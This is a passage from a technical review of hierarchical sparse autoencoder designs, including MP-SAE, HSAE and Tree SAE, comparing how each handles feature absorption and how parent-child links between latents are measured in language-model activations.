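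The examples include a "marriage" latent with a "divorce" sublatent, and a "Bay Area" latent with a "Stanford" sublatent. The concepts in each pair are related, but the second is not a kind of the first. The architecture only requires that a sublatent add something useful when its parent is active, so the hierarchy it learns reflects association as much as meaning.

### Explaining what is left over

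Costa and colleagues' *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents MP-SAE, the Matching Pursuit SAE tested in *SynthSAEBench*. At each step, MP-SAE chooses the decoder column that best matches what is left of the activation. It doesn't store any links between latents.

Suppose a labrador's representation has three parts, "animal", "dog" and "labrador", with strengths 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and the dictionary has one clean column for each. MP-SAE selects the columns in that order, and nothing is left after the third. After each selection, the remainder is perpendicular to the column just selected, which fits the theory that a parent is perpendicular to the difference between it and its child.

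But the algorithm doesn't favor clean columns over absorbed ones. If the dictionary also has a column in the exact direction of this labrador's activation, that column's match is 1.75, the activation's full length. MP-SAE selects it first and stops, so "animal" and "dog" stay off.

Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAE on an artificial tree like the one Bussmann and colleagues used, with 20 features, nine of them children. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this, but made siblings negatively correlated. MP-SAE recovered every feature when siblings were perpendicular or had a correlation of 0.3. It recovered them only partly at 0.6, and all the designs did poorly at 0.9.

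The result is weaker evidence that MP-SAE prevents absorption than it appears. The other SAEs had to match a target of 1.36 active latents per input, while MP-SAE could keep adding latents until almost none of the input was left to reconstruct, so absorption offered little benefit.

Most of the tests on real networks used image models, where MP-SAE reconstructed more of the activations than other designs at the same sparsity. The language test used a tiny model trained on children's stories and did not measure absorption. Cao and colleagues later measured it on GPT-2 Small in *Tree SAE*, with a limit on the number of latents. MP-SAE had the best reconstruction of the four designs they compared but much more absorption than a TopK SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret. *SynthSAEBench* also found that MP-SAE reconstructed well but learned poor latents. Costa and colleagues themselves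 describe MP-SAE as a tool for studying certain kinds of structure, not as a superior design.

### Linking SAEs of different sizes

The designs so far put general and specific latents in one autoencoder. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, instead train four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Their HSAE links most latents to a parent in the next smaller SAE. Each SAE reconstructs the whole activation, so a labrador might activate "animal" in the first, "dog" in the second and "labrador" in the third. The "labrador" latent can write f₁ + f₂ + f₃ because the general latents are in other SAEs.

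Two additions to training tie the levels together. One is a penalty on the difference between what a parent writes and what its children write in total:

‖parent's contribution − sum of children's contributions‖²

The other is random substitution, in which training replaces a latent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions at a rate of 5%, so the two need to be interchangeable. Every 5,000 steps, each latent moves to the parent with the most similar encoder direction, except for the 20% of latents with the weakest matches, which stay without a parent.

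Luo and colleagues compared HSAE with four separately trained SAEs at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, all with an L0 of about 50. The absorption figures below are SAEBench's average score, where lower is better.

| Latents | Absorption, HSAE | Absorption, separate SAEs | Variance explained, HSAE | Variance explained, separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| 4,096 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
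| 8,192 | 4.9% | 9.9% | 68.5% | 68.4% |
| 16,384 | 7.8% | 15.6% | 71.0% | 71.2% |

Absorption in the two larger SAEs fell by half, and reconstruction barely worsened. Automated interpretability scores were also close, while scores for removing spurious correlations were slightly lower at the three larger sizes.

The design was not intended to reduce absorption, but the penalty is a plausible explanation for the reduction. Suppose a "starts with S" latent in the third SAE fires on "short", and its only child is the "starts with S" latent in the fourth. If that child fails to fire on "short", the children's total is zero and the penalty rises. Because the smaller SAE has less absorption, the penalty discourages absorption in the larger one. If the smaller SAE's latent also fails to fire on "short", the penalty would preserve that gap.

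The links are looser than in a real hierarchy, where a parent would fire whenever its child did. On Gemma-2-2B, the parent fired 77% of the time when its child did, compared with 66% when the researchers linked separately trained SAEs by the same rule. On Qwen3-4B, the figures were only 35% and 31%. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the method is at fault or some activations aren't hierarchical. Forcing every latent to have a parent made the levels agree less well, which suggests that some latents don't belong in the tree.

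### Switching children off with their parents

Tree SAE, designed by Cao and colleagues, uses a single dictionary and applies the old rule that a child latent can be active only if its parent is. It divides the latents into two or four layers and assigns each latent in a later layer either to a parent in an earlier layer or to an imaginary root. The encoder computes all activations as usual, then sets a child to zero if its parent is inactive. Training uses a Matryoshka-style loss, with the layers as its groups.

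On a labrador, the "animal", "dog" and "labrador" latents should all fire and write f₁, f₂ and f₃. If "dog" is off, the gate also turns "labrador" off, so "labrador" can't fire in its place. Partial absorption is still possible, because the gate opens for any activation above zero. A "dog" latent that fires at 0.05 on labradors opens the gate but is nearly useless as a measure of how strongly "dog" is present.

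A badly placed child latent may never fire, because its parent rarely fires or fires in the wrong contexts. Training therefore moves dead latents to parents with a large accumulated reconstruction error. Halfway through, it moves any that are still dead to the root, where no gate restricts them and they can absorb other concepts.

Cao and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 latents at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Tree SAEs had about as little first-letter absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than either, and matched Matryoshka SAEs on automated interpretability. With 6,144 latents, Tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but this advantage disappeared with 49,152.

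This reverses the first-letter ranking of Matryoshka and TopK SAEs in the earlier GPT-2 study of letters and concept families. The two studies used different training set-ups and different rules for scoring absorption. Until someone applies both scoring rules to the same SAEs, the Tree SAE result is best read as showing that it matches Matryoshka in one set-up.

### Firing together is not enough

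Researchers often find parents and children in a trained dictionary by measuring coverage, the share of a child's activations on which the parent also fires. Cao and colleagues consider high coverage necessary for a hierarchy but use examples from trained SAEs to show that it isn't sufficient.

One of their false positives involved a latent for time, which fired mainly on words such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". It had perfect coverage of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it also fired faintly on those words. Another latent had no discernible meaning and fired on 20% of all tokens, yet it had perfect coverage of most of the selective latents that the researchers could interpret.

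Both examples come from Tree SAEs, where the gate guarantees perfect coverage for every assigned pair. If the party latent was assigned to the time latent, the time latent's faint activations may have been a side effect of training, since the party latent couldn't fire without them. But Cao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a Matryoshka SAE, at a coverage of 0.98, so gating can't be the whole explanation.

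They therefore add a reconstruction condition. For each child latent, they train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which it fires, and use the probe's direction d* to stand for the child concept. The score of a pair is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where the other two vectors are the latents' decoder columns. Both latents have to help build the child concept. If d* for "dog" is (f₁ + f₂)/√2, clean "animal" and "dog" latents each have a cosine of 0.71 with it and the pair passes. The time latent has a much lower cosine with the party concept, so that pair fails.

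This condition can't replace coverage. A latent that fires on "Mon" and "Poly" as numerical prefixes matched the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent did. The condition also can't detect absorption. If "dog" has fully absorbed "animal", its column is (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and the pair still scores 0.71, even though "animal" never fires on dogs.

The probe is also a weak point. In the simplest case, the only inputs are zero for non-animals, f₁ for other animals and f₁ + f₂ for dogs. The maximum-margin classifier for dogs then points along f₂ alone. The "animal" column is perpendicular to f₂, so even a perfect parent would score 0. Real probes train on much more varied text and may include some of the parent's direction, but whether a pair passes could still depend on how the researcher trains the probe.

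In their main comparison, Cao and colleagues counted a pair as hierarchical if both latents were among the five that best matched the probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other designs. Some pairs the tree assigned still failed this test, so the architecture doesn't guarantee a meaningful link.

### Strict pairs and approximate ones

These results seem to conflict with Dorrell's test on GPT-2 Small, which found no pair of latents in which the child never fired without the parent. Cao and colleagues found such pairs in Tree SAEs on the same model. An ordinary TopK SAE must have contained some too, because they report the average overlap between the decoder columns of its pairs with perfect coverage.

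How often the latents fire could explain much of the difference. Dorrell mainly tested latents that fired more than 325 times in the sample. If a pair's true coverage is 98% and exceptions are independent, a child that fires 325 times has about a 0.1% chance of showing no exceptions, compared with 67% for a child that fires 20 times. Cao and colleagues describe no comparable frequency cut-off for this count, so some of their perfect pairs may have exceptions that didn't appear in the sample because the child rarely fires.

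Whether an SAE keeps a strict pair may also depend on its type. An L1 penalty rewards breaking up the pair, but TopK with enough slots doesn't, so a TopK SAE could keep it. Tree SAEs and the nested design of Muchane and colleagues create strict pairs by construction.

Approximate hierarchies, such as the 66% coverage between separately trained SAEs, don't conflict with Dorrell's result, because a few exceptions can be enough for a pair to pass the condition. Zhang's evidence from Pythia-160m is about the directions of decoder columns, not which latents fire together, so it doesn't require strict pairs either. Running both tests on the same L1 and TopK SAEs, with the same frequency cut-off, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

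### What an imposed tree costs

Many concepts have more than one parent. For example, the word "short" starts with S and is also an adjective. Tree SAE and HSAE allow each latent only one parent. If Tree SAE places "short" under "adjective", the gate does not stop the "short" latent from absorbing "starts with S". The design of Muchane and colleagues would need a separate "short" sublatent under each parent. MP-SAE avoids the problem because it has no tree.

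*Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) considers penalties whose groups overlap without forming a tree, which would allow "short" to belong to both parents. The key optimisation step is harder with these penalties but remains efficient when a group's size is measured by its largest entry. The designs for language models have not yet used such groups, perhaps because a gate with a single parent is much simpler to train.

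Gating also passes errors down the tree. Suppose each of the three latents in the chain would correctly detect its concept 95% of the time if its gate were open, and the errors are independent. "Labrador" then fires on only 0.95³, or 86%, of labradors. A failure at the top can hide the whole branch, whereas with absorption a person monitoring the model still sees the specific latent when the general one doesn't fire. For rare and important concepts, losing the whole branch could be worse than absorption.

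The imposed structure also makes some results hard to interpret. A Tree SAE has perfect coverage because of its gate, so that result isn't evidence about the language model. HSAE's loss includes agreement between parents and children, so better agreement mainly confirms that training worked. Luo and colleagues therefore also had a language model judge whether pairs of latents had a parent-child relationship, based on the texts that activated them. HSAE's pairs passed more often than those from separate SAEs. This is better evidence because the judgments weren't used in training, although a pair can look hierarchical in its strongest examples and still have gaps elsewhere.

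First-letter absorption is another fairly independent check, on which HSAE and Tree SAE improve on ordinary SAEs without reconstructing activations less accurately. This supports the view that absorption depends on the training set-up, but it is much weaker evidence that the learned trees reflect structure in the model. Training each design on artificial activations with the same feature frequencies but no hierarchy would be a direct control. If a design still produced convincing trees, the trees it finds in language models would deserve much less trust.
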